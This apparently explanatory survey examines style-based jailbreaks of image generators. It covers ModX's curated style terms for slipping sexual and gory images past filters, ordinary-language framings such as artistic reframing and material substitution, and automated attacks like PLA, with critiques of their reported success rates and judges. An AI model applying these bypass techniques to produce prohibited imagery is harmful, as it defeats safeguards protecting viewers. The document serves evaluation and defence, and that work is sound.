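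The language of a prompt can also affect how well a model matches the requested style. *OneIG-Bench* has a Chinese version, translated by hand from the English prompts. Of the ten models and variants scored in both languages, nine matched the requested styles less well in Chinese, though usually by a small margin. GPT-4o's style score, for example, fell from 0.462 to 0.449. An English-only safety test can't show whether the filter or the generator can interpret a style description in Chinese.

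### How many combinations does a test need?

A prompt can name several elements of style at once, so the number of possible tests grows quickly. Suppose a tester chooses 8 media, 6 textures, 6 moods and 8 illustrative domains. Taking one of each gives

$$8 \times 6 \times 6 \times 8 = 2{,}304$$

style descriptions. Applying them all to 10 subjects and making 4 images each time would take 92,160 images.

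Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, needs far fewer prompts. It requires only that every pair of values from different categories appear together at least once. "Watercolour" has to appear with "melancholy" and with "railway poster", but the three don't have to appear in the same prompt. This example has 292 pairs, and each style description covers six of them.

The test needs at least 64 descriptions, because there are 8 × 8 pairs of medium and domain and each description can contain only one pair. In this case, 64 are also enough. The tester draws a grid with a row for each medium and a column for each domain, then writes a texture and a mood in each square. Every texture and every mood must appear in each row and column, and every texture must be paired with every mood somewhere in the grid. The tester can construct such a grid from orthogonal Latin squares. With 10 subjects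 and 4 images of each subject per description, the test takes 2,560 images, one thirty-sixth of the full number.

Using fewer descriptions means the test can miss failures that depend on three values together. Suppose the model adds an unrequested sea view to a village only when the prompt combines watercolour, a cheerful mood and a railway poster. There are 384 combinations of medium, mood and domain, and the pairwise test includes 64 of them, so it has a one-in-six chance of including this one. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 384 descriptions, or 15,360 images.

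Failures are also hard to trace in a pairwise test. Each medium is paired with each domain only once, so if the watercolour railway poster fails, the texture or mood in that description could be the cause. The tester has to run it again, changing one value at a time. It also makes sense to add 40 images of the same subjects with no style description, since the subjects alone might cause failures. No arrangement of the listed values will reveal a problem with a style missing from the list.

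### What a clean result shows

In the pairwise test, each style description gets 40 images. Suppose that none of the 40 breaks the rules. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent images is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the usual upper limit for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 40 images fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/40, or 7.5%, by the rule of three. The exact calculation gives 7.2%. A style description that fails about once in 14 images could therefore pass the test without a failure.

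However, the 40 images may not be independent. The four images of each subject come from the same prompt and differ only in their random noise, so they will tend to pass or fail together. If they always did, the 40 images would provide only as much evidence as 10, and the limit would rise to about 26%.

If none of the 2,560 images fail, pooling them all lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.12%, but that limit applies only to the average across this particular mix of styles. One of the 64 descriptions could fail 7% of the time and add only 0.11 percentage points to that average. Pooling by medium is a reasonable compromise. Each medium appears in 320 images, so no failures among them would put the limit for that medium at about 0.9%.

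With a fixed number of images, a tester has to choose between trying more styles and making more images of each. The same 2,560 images could cover 256 style descriptions with 10 images each, one per subject. If a description fails half the time, 10 independent images have a 99.9% chance of including at least one failure, so a broad first pass is a good way to find serious weaknesses. Detecting rare failures takes many more images. Lowering the upper limit on one description's failure rate to 1% takes about 300 images, or 19,200 for all 64 descriptions.

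### Extending human ideas with language models

People can think of tests that a grid of categories would miss, but they work slowly. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used language models to expand on human ideas. They started from the 3,748 unique prompts in Adversarial Nibbler, a public collection from a competition to find innocent-seeming prompts that produce unsafe pictures. They selected 1,000 of these as seeds, 250 each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence. They also grouped the participants' notes on how their prompts worked into seven strategies, which include vagueness, negation and changes of place or demographic group, but not style.

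For each seed and strategy, four language models wrote five variants apiece. Software then compared the 20 candidates and kept four that differed strongly from one another. This should have produced 28 new prompts per seed, or 28,000 in all, but the models refused some requests, so the final number was 27,650. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing, whereas collecting the original prompts had taken months.

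The researchers generated one image from each new prompt with each of five generators, DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They checked the images with three detectors. NudeNet detects nudity, Stable Diffusion's safety checker measures similarity to a list of sexual concepts, and Q16 detects a wider range of inappropriate content. For comparison, the team also tested the human prompts and prompts that language models wrote from a seed alone or a strategy alone. The table shows the percentage of images flagged.

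| Prompts | NudeNet | Safety checker | Q16 | Different places and groups | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human seeds | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 | 5.28 |
| Written from a seed alone | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 | 6.34 |
| Written from a strategy alone | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 | 5.99 |
| Written from both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 | 7.48 |

Quaye and colleagues describe the expanded set's success rates as comparable to those of the human prompts. That is generous, since the share of its images flagged was a quarter lower with NudeNet and more than a third lower with Q16. But the comparison may be unfair to the expanded set, because the images for the human prompts were those that participants had submitted to the competition, presumably because they looked unsafe.

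The safety checker's higher figure is also hard to interpret. It flagged 40.7% of the images from the bias prompts, slightly more than the 39.6% from the sexual prompts, even though it is designed to detect only sexual content. Either many of the bias prompts produced sexualised images or the checker made many errors.

The researchers used software to pick out the names of places, nationalities, and religious or political groups. Diversity rose, but by less than the ninefold increase in the raw count of names. Entropy, which measures both how many different names there are and how evenly the prompts use them, rose from 5.28 to 7.48. That is equivalent to going from about 39 equally common names to about 179, so by this measure diversity rose between four and five times. The expanded set is also almost 28 times as large as the human one, and more prompts will usually contain more names. A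 fairer comparison would count the names in a random 1,000 of the new prompts.

Quaye and colleagues also instructed the language models to vary places and demographic groups, and measured diversity in exactly those respects. They acknowledge that the models may fill gaps in their cultural knowledge with stereotypes, and that a narrow set of seeds can lead to narrow expansions. The same method could widen a style set if the seeds came from people who know many visual traditions. Style would have to be one of the strategies, and the measure of diversity would have to count media, textures, moods and illustrative domains instead of place names.

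## How well have style-based attacks worked?

Liu and colleagues built their style set to find unsafe images, unlike the sets compared so far, by collecting style terms that had appeared with unsafe pictures. They tested their attack, ModX, on four leading generators of the time. A classifier flagged 74% of the images they requested with harmless subjects and 53% of those with prohibited subjects. Results were in the same range in a smaller study that used only ordinary language, with no software to choose the words. These success rates come largely from automatic classifiers, which make mistakes, and several of the generators have since been withdrawn.

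### How ModX chose its styles

Image filters check for blood, nudity and similar content, but some kinds of art, such as horror film posters, normally contain it. ModX is based on Liu and colleagues' argument that filters are therefore more lenient with certain genres, and that a style description can get a picture past the filter by moving it into one of them. The researchers could not check this directly because the filters are secret.

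They gathered terms from 839 images, using tags on art websites, prompts people had shared and suggestions from CLIP Interrogator. Removing duplicates left 717 terms: 267 for flavor (stylistic or thematic details), 157 for artist, 116 for movement, 95 for trending (styles and websites popular at the time) and 82 for medium. For each request, software picked terms close in meaning to the kind of harm sought, then kept the combinations that stayed closest to the original request.

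The ranking of terms depended on the kind of harm, not the subject, so the main experiment used at most 15 of the 717 terms for each kind. Because these few styles were carefully selected, the results don't measure how risky a typical style is.

Liu and colleagues restrict access to the collection and have not released the attack code. They reported their findings to the companies concerned, and OpenAI and Google acknowledged the weakness.

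### Results on four generators

The main experiment covered sexual images and gore. For each category, the researchers used ten harmless and ten prohibited subjects, with ten prompts per subject, for a total of 400 prompts. They requested four images per prompt from each of the four generators, or 6,400 images in all. They turned off automatic prompt rewriting in products that had it, which isolates the effect of their own wording but makes the test less like ordinary use.

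Both rates in the table are shares of all the images requested, so refusals count as failures. The averages cover sexual images and gore together.

| | Harmless subject: returned | Harmless subject: flagged | Prohibited subject: returned | Prohibited subject: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 89% | 83% | 72% | 45% |
| Imagen 3 | 83% | 71% | 54% | 20% |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 94% | 77% | 89% | 78% |
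| Stable Diffusion 3 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 68% |
| Average | 92% | 74% | 79% | 53% |

Stable Diffusion 3 never refused a request, so its results show how the prompts changed the images but not whether they could get past a filter. It also had the lowest success rate with harmless subjects. DALL·E 3 refused to produce about one image in nine, but the classifier flagged 93% of the images it returned, compared with 63% for Stable Diffusion 3. The most likely explanation is that DALL·E 3 followed style descriptions more closely. A generator that is better at drawing styles may be easier to attack when the subject is harmless and the harm comes from the style.

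The generators differed more on prohibited subjects. Imagen 3 refused almost half of the requests, and only 20% of the images requested from it were flagged. Midjourney did about equally badly with both kinds of subject.

Attacks aimed at gore succeeded more often than those aimed at sexual content, by 79% to 67% with harmless subjects and 62% to 44% with prohibited ones. The first gap is hard to interpret because the harmless subjects were animals and vehicles for gore but occupations for sexual images, and a model might treat these subjects differently in any style.

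The sexual images also scored closer to the classifier's threshold than the gory ones. Liu and colleagues converted the classifier's output to a score from 0 to 100 and counted anything over 50 as unsafe. With harmless subjects, the flagged sexual images averaged about 66 (standard deviation about 6) and the flagged gory images averaged 83 (standard deviation about 10). If the scores followed a bell curve, raising the threshold to 70 would remove about three-quarters of the sexual successes but only a tenth of the gory ones. The study's definition of "explicit" includes merely suggestive pictures, so some of its successes may have been fairly mild.

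### Other harms and older versions

The researchers also tried prompts for disturbing, hateful and political images, all with prohibited subjects. Average success rates across the four generators were 68% for disturbing images, 70% for hateful ones and 65% for political ones. Imagen 3 resisted the political prompts best, by refusing requests rather than producing safer images. It returned 21% of the images, and the classifier flagged most of those. Midjourney refused nothing in these three categories, and the classifier flagged 91% of its political images.

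Six more models and versions gave a rough view of change over time. Newer versions were not consistently safer:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 2 and 3, harmless subjects, sexual | 19% | 64% |
| Imagen 2 and 3, harmless subjects, gore | 42% | 76% |
| Midjourney 4 and 6.1, prohibited subjects, gore | 69% | 93% |
| DALL·E 2 and 3, harmless subjects, sexual | 87% | 75% |
| Stable Diffusion XL and 3, harmless subjects, sexual | 69% | 60% |

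Much of the change between Imagen 2 and Imagen 3 came from fewer refusals. With harmless subjects, Imagen 2 returned 23% of the sexual images requested and Imagen 3 returned 80%. Google may have loosened a filter that had been blocking many innocent requests, though the study can't show this.

In this part of the study, the paper reports a bypass rate of 75% and an attack success rate of 88% for DALL·E 2 on sexual images of prohibited subjects. They can't both be right, because every successful attack also counts as a bypass. If the bypass rate is correct, the average attack success rate for the six models is at most 67%, not the published 69%. The error doesn't affect the main experiment.

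### How much did the style add?

Some of ModX's success with prohibited subjects may have come from its milder wording. The researchers didn't test that wording without a style description, but they did compare ModX with SurrogatePrompt, an earlier attack that works by replacing sensitive words. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of requested images returned, followed by the percentage flagged.

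| | Sexual: SurrogatePrompt | Sexual: ModX | Gore: SurrogatePrompt | Gore: ModX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 25 / 4 | 69 / 37 | 55 / 27 | 65 / 52 |
| Imagen 3 | 29 / 9 | 52 / 18 | 48 / 13 | 59 / 21 |
| Midjourney 6.1 | 70 / 19 | 77 / 61 | 89 / 39 | 98 / 89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 100 / 16 | 100 / 62 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 74 |

On average, SurrogatePrompt succeeded with 12% of the sexual images and 26% of the gory ones, while ModX succeeded with about 45% and 59%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the success rate rose from 16% with SurrogatePrompt to 62% with ModX. The model returned every image under both attacks, so ModX's prompts must have changed what the images showed rather than getting more of them past a filter.

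Some results also support the claim about tolerant filters. DALL·E 3 returned 69% of ModX's sexual images but only 25% of SurrogatePrompt's. On Midjourney, however, the return rates were similar and the success rates were very different. For most of these generators, the style seems to have affected what the model drew more than whether the filter let it through. Imagen 3 is the exception, because ModX got more images through but the returned images weren't much more likely to be flagged.

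The comparison has two weaknesses. The attacks used different replacement words, so style was not the only difference between them. Liu and colleagues also ran the rival attack themselves, following its published settings, and may have tuned their own attack more carefully.

### Mood, medium and the other categories

In a separate test, the researchers used only the three top-ranked terms from one category at a time. They again counted success as a share of the images requested.

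| Terms used | Harmless subject: sexual | Harmless subject: gore | Prohibited subject: sexual | Prohibited subject: gore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | 53% | 56% | 16% | 21% |
| Flavor | 46% | 52% | 35% | 42% |
| Movement | 28% | 34% | 12% | 10% |
| Medium | 23% | 32% | 11% | 13% |
| Trending | 21% | 19% | 24% | 29% |
| All five | 68% | 78% | 45% | 60% |

Of the five categories, flavor comes closest to mood. Flavor terms worked about three times as often as medium terms with prohibited subjects, and roughly twice as often or slightly less with harmless ones. This suggests that a picture's mood affects whether it turns out unsafe more than its medium does. In the lighthouse example, "melancholy" would deserve more of a tester's attention than "watercolour".

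Flavor also includes themes, however, which can describe a picture's subject rather than its style, and some of its advantage may come from these terms. Category size also matters. The three best flavor terms came from a list of 267 and the three best medium terms from a list of 82, so the flavor terms were more strictly selected. With harmless subjects, the three largest categories had the three highest success rates. That pattern doesn't hold for prohibited subjects, where trending terms did better than artist terms, so list size can't explain everything. A fairer test would draw the same number of mood and medium terms at random.

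Artist names worked well as attacks when paired with harmless subjects, which fits the earlier evidence that a name can lead a generator to include the artist's usual subjects. They also led to the most refusals. Generators returned 76% of the sexual images requested with an artist's name, compared with 92% for medium terms. Some of those refusals may have been over imitating an artist rather than sexual content.

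The results for trending terms are a reason for caution. Adding these terms to harmless subjects still produced flagged images about 20% of the time, although many of the terms give little information about how a picture should look. The terms may be associated with unsafe images in the training data, or the classifier may have flagged harmless pictures. Running the same subjects without a style description would have shown how many images the classifier flags anyway.

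Using all five categories worked best, but the effects didn't simply add up. Suppose each category had its own independent chance of making a sexual image of a harmless subject. The chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - (0.47 \times 0.54 \times 0.72 \times 0.77 \times 0.79) \approx 0.89$$

The measured rate was 68%. The categories probably overlap, since an artist's name and a mood often push the picture in the same direction. Liu and colleagues suggest that a generator can respond to only a limited amount of style information and ignores some of the rest.

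### What the theory proves

The paper also offers a mathematical argument that styles can move pictures towards prohibited content. It assumes that small changes to a prompt cause only limited changes to the text encoder's output, and that these cause only limited changes to the noise estimate, a property called Lipschitz continuity. The average change in the pictures is then at most $C\lVert l \rVert$, where $l$ is the added style description, $\lVert l \rVert$ is its size and $C$ is a constant.

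The argument measures the difference between two sets of pictures by the Wasserstein distance, $W_1$. If each set is a pile of sand, this is the least average distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. Call the ordinary pictures $D_b$, the pictures made with the added style $D_m$ and the prohibited pictures $D_{\text{nsfw}}$. The starting distance between ordinary and prohibited pictures is $\Delta$. Going from the styled pictures to the prohibited ones directly can't be longer than going by way of the ordinary ones, which is the triangle inequality, so

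$$W_1(D_m, D_{\text{nsfw}}) \le W_1(D_m, D_b) + W_1(D_b, D_{\text{nsfw}}) \le C\lVert l \rVert + \Delta$$

The inequality doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a suitable style can bring the pictures closer to the prohibited set. Since $C\lVert l \rVert$ can't be negative, the upper limit on the new distance is never below the starting distance, $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is 10 and $C\lVert l \rVert$ is 2, the inequality shows only that the new distance is at most 12. The pictures could be closer to the prohibited set than before, farther from it or at the same distance. The same limit would hold for a style description that made every picture more innocent.

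The triangle inequality also gives a lower limit, which the paper doesn't discuss:

$$W_1(D_m, D_{\text{nsfw}}) \ge \Delta - C\lVert l \rVert$$

In the example, the styled pictures must stay a distance of at least 8 from the prohibited set. This is a problem for the paper's advice to keep $\lVert l \rVert$ small, because a small change can't move the pictures far in any direction. According to the paper's last theorem, a suitable style exists as long as $\lVert l \rVert$ stays below a certain value, but a prompt with no style description also meets that condition.

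The proof also has a gap because it compares the noise estimates for the original and styled prompts at each denoising step as if both started from the same noisy image, but the two images differ after the first step. The equations don't include filters either, so the theorems can't show that a styled picture would get past one.

None of this undermines the measured success rates, which don't depend on the theory. The case for ModX rests on its experiments.

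### Attacks in ordinary language

ModX needed software to choose its terms. Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, asked whether people could get similar results just by wording their requests carefully. The group, based mainly at the University of Nottingham, studied both chatbots and image generators. For images, it described three approaches besides artistic reframing and educational framing, which make a picture look like a work of art or a teaching aid:

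- Lifestyle framing places the sensitive content in a detailed fashion or interior scene.
- Material substitution describes a figure as if it were made of something other than flesh.
- Ambiguous action puts a threatening detail into an apparently harmless story.

Artistic and educational framing work mainly through style. Material substitution does so in part, because a sculptor's material is an artistic medium. Lifestyle framing mixes style with subject. Ambiguous action changes what happens in the picture, so its results provide little evidence about style.

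The 2025 paper includes example pictures for each approach but gives no success rates for images. Its percentages are all for chatbots. It shows that such attacks can work, but not how often. The researchers also note that many image prompts passed the first checks and were caught only after generation, so the image filters helped.

The group supplied numbers in its 2026 paper on low-effort attacks. Mustafa and colleagues made 150 attempts with each approach and reported these success rates for artistic reframing:

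| Generator | Artistic reframing |
|---|---|
| Grok | 69.33% |
| Sora | 66.67% |
| Gemini | 62.00% |
| Qwen | 59.67% |

Material substitution had the highest success rates, at 69% to 74%, and educational framing worked in 50% to 57% of attempts. The similar results across generators suggest a weakness shared by several companies' products, but they are weak evidence about which product is safest. With 150 attempts on each generator, a rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so even the gap between Grok and Qwen could be due to chance. The margin would be wider if many of the attempts used similar prompts.

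Four of the 20 percentages don't fit the stated design of 150 attempts. A rate of 59.67%, for example, would mean 89.5 successes. All four would fit 300 attempts, or an average of two people's judgements, but the paper mentions neither. Its description of the experiment also names Stable Diffusion, while the results list Grok instead.

The method of judging the images is another weakness. Mustafa and colleagues relied on existing safety checkers and visual inspection, which they say may not match human judgement or the companies' own rules. This matters most for material substitution and artistic reframing, where a classifier may flag a nude statue that a company's policy would allow.

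The paper says that direct requests are typically blocked, but it doesn't report how often each generator refused the same requests when they were made plainly, so there is no baseline for the 60% to 69% for artistic reframing. The results are also becoming dated. Tom's Guide reported in 2026 that OpenAI had removed Sora 2. The study doesn't say which version of Sora it tested, but either way we can't assume that the results apply to OpenAI's current image generator.

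### Compared with automated attacks

Many earlier attacks use software to improve a prompt by trial and error. *PLA* (2025), one of the strongest, adjusts its prompts according to how closely the returned images match a target. Mustafa and colleagues compared their approaches with *PLA* and five other automated attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using three detectors to judge the images. The table gives the average success rate across the detectors, first with one image per prompt and then with four, where a prompt succeeds if any of the four is flagged.

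| Attack | One image | Any of four images |
|---|---|---|
| *PLA* | 65.8% | 86.6% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 58.4% | 77.8% |
| Material substitution | 52.6% | 71.6% |
| Artistic reframing | 29.8% | 53.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 29.8% | 50.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 20.2% | 37.9% |

The averages for the two ordinary-language approaches are recalculated from the paper's results for each detector, because its printed averages don't match those results. For example, the printed average for artistic reframing is 50.25% for four images, but the results for the three detectors average 53.58%. The largest error is for lifestyle framing, printed as 35.54% instead of 45.53%.

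On these figures, an ordinary request framed as art does about as well as Ring-A-Bell and better than SneakyPrompt, though the best automated attacks do much better. That would be worrying, since far more people can write a sentence than run an optimisation program. The comparison is loose, though, because Mustafa and colleagues apparently copied the results for the automated attacks from *PLA*, which they match to the last decimal place, instead of running the attacks again. *PLA* used 100 prompts about nudity, while Mustafa and colleagues describe a set, adapted into everyday language, that also includes violence. They also refer to Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of 1.5, and they left out the stronger of the two *PLA* versions, which reached 91%.

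Attacks that do well on Stable Diffusion can do much worse on a commercial service. *PLA* tested DALL·E 3 with 20 prompts about nudity and 20 about violence, using six human judges instead of software to assess the images. Its two versions succeeded on 38% and 45% of the nudity prompts, again counting a prompt as a success if any of its four images succeeded. SneakyPrompt succeeded on under 7%. The drop could come from DALL·E 3's stronger safeguards, the human judges or both. On the violence prompts, the better version of *PLA* succeeded 52% of the time and Ring-A-Bell 51%, so *PLA*'s large lead over Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion almost disappeared.

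These results can't be compared directly with ModX's 35% for sexual images of prohibited subjects on DALL·E 3, because that figure is a rate per image, not per prompt. ModX's rate per prompt would be 35% if the four images from each prompt always succeeded or failed together, and $1 - 0.65^4$, or about 82%, if they were independent. ModX could therefore be a little less effective than *PLA* on DALL·E 3 or nearly twice as effective, even before allowing for the different prompts and judges.

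## How much of the reported success is real?

Some of the reported success is real, but published success rates for attacks on commercial image generators are often far too high. In September 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle reran several automated attacks and compared the usual judges with human labels. One attack, RPG-RT, had a published success rate of 31% on DALL·E 3, but in the rerun a better judge found violations in only 0.3% of its attempts. The team's own method, RISE, reached 13% on the same generator after people checked the images. The team did not rerun ModX or the ordinary-language attacks, so the study can't directly correct their rates, but the errors it found could affect them too.

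### How RISE counts a success

The team labelled about 1,300 images from several generators as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only explicit violations as successes. For each kind of content, they wrote strict criteria, revised them after seeing mistakes in small trial runs, and finalized them before the main comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model from Google, used these criteria to score each image from 0 to 1. The team flagged images that scored 0.7 or higher, and in the main tests a person then had to confirm the violation.

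RISE uses a language model to revise general instructions for writing prompts, keeps the instructions that work best and reuses them on new scenes. The team has withheld the instructions, so outsiders can't tell how many of the successes depended on style.

The main test covered female nudity, which all the targets prohibit and which people label more consistently than other content. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which at least one of three images succeeded.

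| | Search: flagged | Search: confirmed | Reuse: flagged | Reuse: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 11.8% | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 10.3% | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 2.3% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| Leonardo.ai | 46.1% | 40.1% | not run | not run |

The attacks succeeded least often against GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0. OpenAI says the safeguards in Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those in Images 2.0, with some additions. The low success rate is therefore relevant to Images 2.5, though the exact figure may differ.

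The 13.3% figure for DALL·E 3 comes from about 500 prompts, so its margin of error from chance alone is about 3 percentage points. It applies to a persistent attacker, since the software tried instructions more often if they were already working. It may also be slightly too low, because people apparently reviewed only the images that Gemini had flagged.

For four other kinds of content, Gemini flagged too many images for people to review them all. In most cases the team instead multiplied the flagged rate by Gemini's precision, which is the share of flagged images that people agree are violations. These are the resulting estimates, again as a percentage of prompts:

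| | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

People checked all of the 0.9%. A different language model wrote the self-injury and violence prompts for DALL·E 3, so DALL·E 3's low rates in those categories don't prove that it was safer than the newer generators.

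The nudity results show how rough the adjustment is. Multiplying the flagged rate by precision gives 16.4% for DALL·E 3, but people confirmed 13.3%. For the other two generators, the estimate is within a percentage point of the confirmed rate.

### Why the earlier rates fell

Most earlier studies relied on automated judges that make many mistakes. The table compares four judges at detecting nudity. Each cell lists precision first, then recall, which is the share of true violations that the judge flags.

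| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini with the strict criteria | 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.91 |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.95 |
| Q16 | 0.27 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| NudeNet | 0.67 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.24 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

InternVL2, an open multimodal model, finds most violations, but about two-thirds of the images it flags are not explicit. NudeNet misses most violations, though it did much better on Leonardo.ai, where it found 55%, presumably because that service lets more blatant pictures through.

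One of the detectors from *ART* flagged all or nearly all of the 189 DALL·E 3 images in the nudity sample, although people had labelled only 53 of them explicit. *ART* counts an image as unsafe if any one detector flags it, so a single oversensitive detector can decide the result.

A weak judge distorts the results more when an attack is trained on its scores. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained an attack to trigger a detector from the developer Falconsai, and it reached a 100% success rate according to that detector. Gemini, using the strict criteria, found no violations. The attack had learned to trigger the detector without producing prohibited pictures. When the researchers trained it with Gemini's scores instead, 13% of its images succeeded on a local test system with permissive moderation, and none succeeded when they made the moderation strict.

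Bad judging doesn't explain every drop in success rate. SneakyPrompt and two similar attacks still succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on older open models, close to their published rates. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero, even according to their own judges. The most likely reason is DALL·E 3's safeguards.

Some of the zeros may also understate the attacks' success. The team had to rebuild one attack without its original code and replace unpublished prompts for others. DALL·E 3 may have changed too, since human judges in *PLA* had earlier credited SneakyPrompt with a few successes on it.

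### The arithmetic of errors and repeated tries

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images and 50 of them break the rules, a true rate of 5%. The number that a judge flags is

$$\text{flagged} = \frac{\text{violations} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

With the DALL·E 3 figures, InternVL2 would flag 50 × 0.79 / 0.35 ≈ 113 of 1,000 images, and NudeNet would flag 50 × 0.08 / 0.67 ≈ 6. For the same images, a study using InternVL2 would report a success rate of 11.3%, and one using NudeNet would report 0.6%.

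This calculation assumes that precision stays the same, but precision depends on the base rate, the share of images that really are violations. In the labelled DALL·E 3 sample the base rate was 28%, because the team deliberately included many high-scoring images. InternVL2 wrongly flagged about 78 of the 136 images that weren't explicit, or 57%. If it made the same mistake on 57% of the 950 harmless images in the example, the numbers would look very different:

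| | Flagged if precision stays the same | Flagged if the false alarm rate stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 | 113 | about 580 |
| NudeNet | 6 | about 18 |

InternVL2's precision would then be only 7%. The true precision is probably between the values in the two columns, since the harmless images in the sample were unusually hard to judge. A precision figure from one study can't simply be used to correct the results of another.

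Repeated tries also raise the reported rate. If each image has a 10% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1 - 0.9^n$, or 27% for three tries and 34% for four. False alarms add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless images, a useless attack would appear to succeed on 14% of prompts after three tries and 19% after four.

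The RPG-RT rerun is an extreme case, with 30 attempts for each of 33 prompts. NudeNet flagged at least one image for 17 prompts, or 52%. If the attempts were independent, a flag rate of 2.4% per image would be enough to produce that result. Gemini accepted 3 of the 990 attempts, or 0.3%. Those came from at most three prompts, so the success rate per prompt was at most 9%. Part of the fall from 52% to 0.3% therefore comes from counting attempts instead of prompts.

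Repeated attempts with the same prompt are rarely independent. In the rerun of another attack, FGPI, a local judge counted 55 of 75 prompts as successful, while Gemini counted five. Those five prompts produced all the successful images, 2.9% of the total. If the five attempts per prompt had been independent, a 2.9% success rate per image would have produced about ten successful prompts. Successes cluster because some prompts work repeatedly and most never do, so a study needs to report success rates both per image and per prompt.

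### Why an artistic style makes judging harder

A style changes the colours, textures and outlines that an image classifier depends on. It may mistake a dark palette with a lot of red for gore, or miss a nude body painted in loose brushwork. *VisualErase* (2026), a study of how to remove concepts from image generators, gives a list of false positives from the nudity detector NudeNet that includes armour, puppets, covered people and abstract textures that resemble a body. Two attacks on the study's own defence succeeded 19.5% and 30.5% of the time when measured with NudeNet, but a stricter check found no recognisable target anatomy in any of those images. The stricter check also makes the defence look better, so it would be more convincing if an independent team had done it.

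NudeNet can overcount in one study and undercount in another partly because testers use different thresholds. *VisualErase* used a NudeNet threshold of 0.45, whereas *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) used 0.8 to reduce false positives. The second study also warns that a picture can pass because it has degraded beyond recognition. Tests of style attacks have a similar problem, because a very abstract style may lower the score by making the subject unrecognisable.

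People disagree about these pictures too. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of images and would agree on 51% by chance, kappa is 0.29 / 0.49, or about 0.59. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

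Kharlapenko and colleagues used a version of kappa for three or more annotators. The table shows how well the annotators agreed with one another and how well Gemini matched their labels on DALL·E 3 images.

| | Kappa between people | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.46–0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Self-injury | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Graphic violence | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
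| Suicide | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Hate | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The annotators all belonged to the research team and had little guidance, so better instructions might have reduced their disagreement. But some images are ambiguous. A red liquid, for example, may look like blood until the viewer notices the objects around it. With this much disagreement, some of Gemini's apparent errors may be labeling errors.

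Judging whether an attack succeeded is much easier when the harmful content is text. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) studied attacks that make a generator write harmful text inside a picture. Its automated judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. A judge can compare text in a picture with the attacker's request, but it can't use a comparison like that to decide whether a painted wound is graphic.

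For a study of style, the greatest danger is a judge that makes more mistakes with some styles than with others. Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures break the rules in both a plain style and a gloomy one, and the judge finds 80% of the violations in each. If it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless plain pictures and 20% of the harmless gloomy ones, the measured rates are

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 9.8\%$$

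$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 26\%$$

The gloomy style would seem to make the attack more than twice as successful, although it had no effect on the true rate.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) shows how to test for this problem, though for attacks in which a picture is the input and text is the output. One person labelled 250 samples from four experimental conditions, and the researchers estimated how the success rate in each condition would change if human labels replaced the judge's. The changes ranged from a fall of 3.4 percentage points to a rise of 7.2, too small to reverse any of the main comparisons. The same check would work for styles, with separate samples of photographs, paintings and comics. RISE's agreement figures can't replace it because they don't distinguish between styles.

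### Is a gruesome ship a violation?

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of a violation. Liu and colleagues count a harmless subject in an unsafe artistic form, such as a ship in a gory style, as a full success for the attacker. There is a reasonable case for this, because viewers react to the picture, not the prompt. A child who sees a mutilated frog is just as upset if the user typed only "frog". Similarly, an innocent subject such as a teacher does not excuse a picture that the style has made pornographic.

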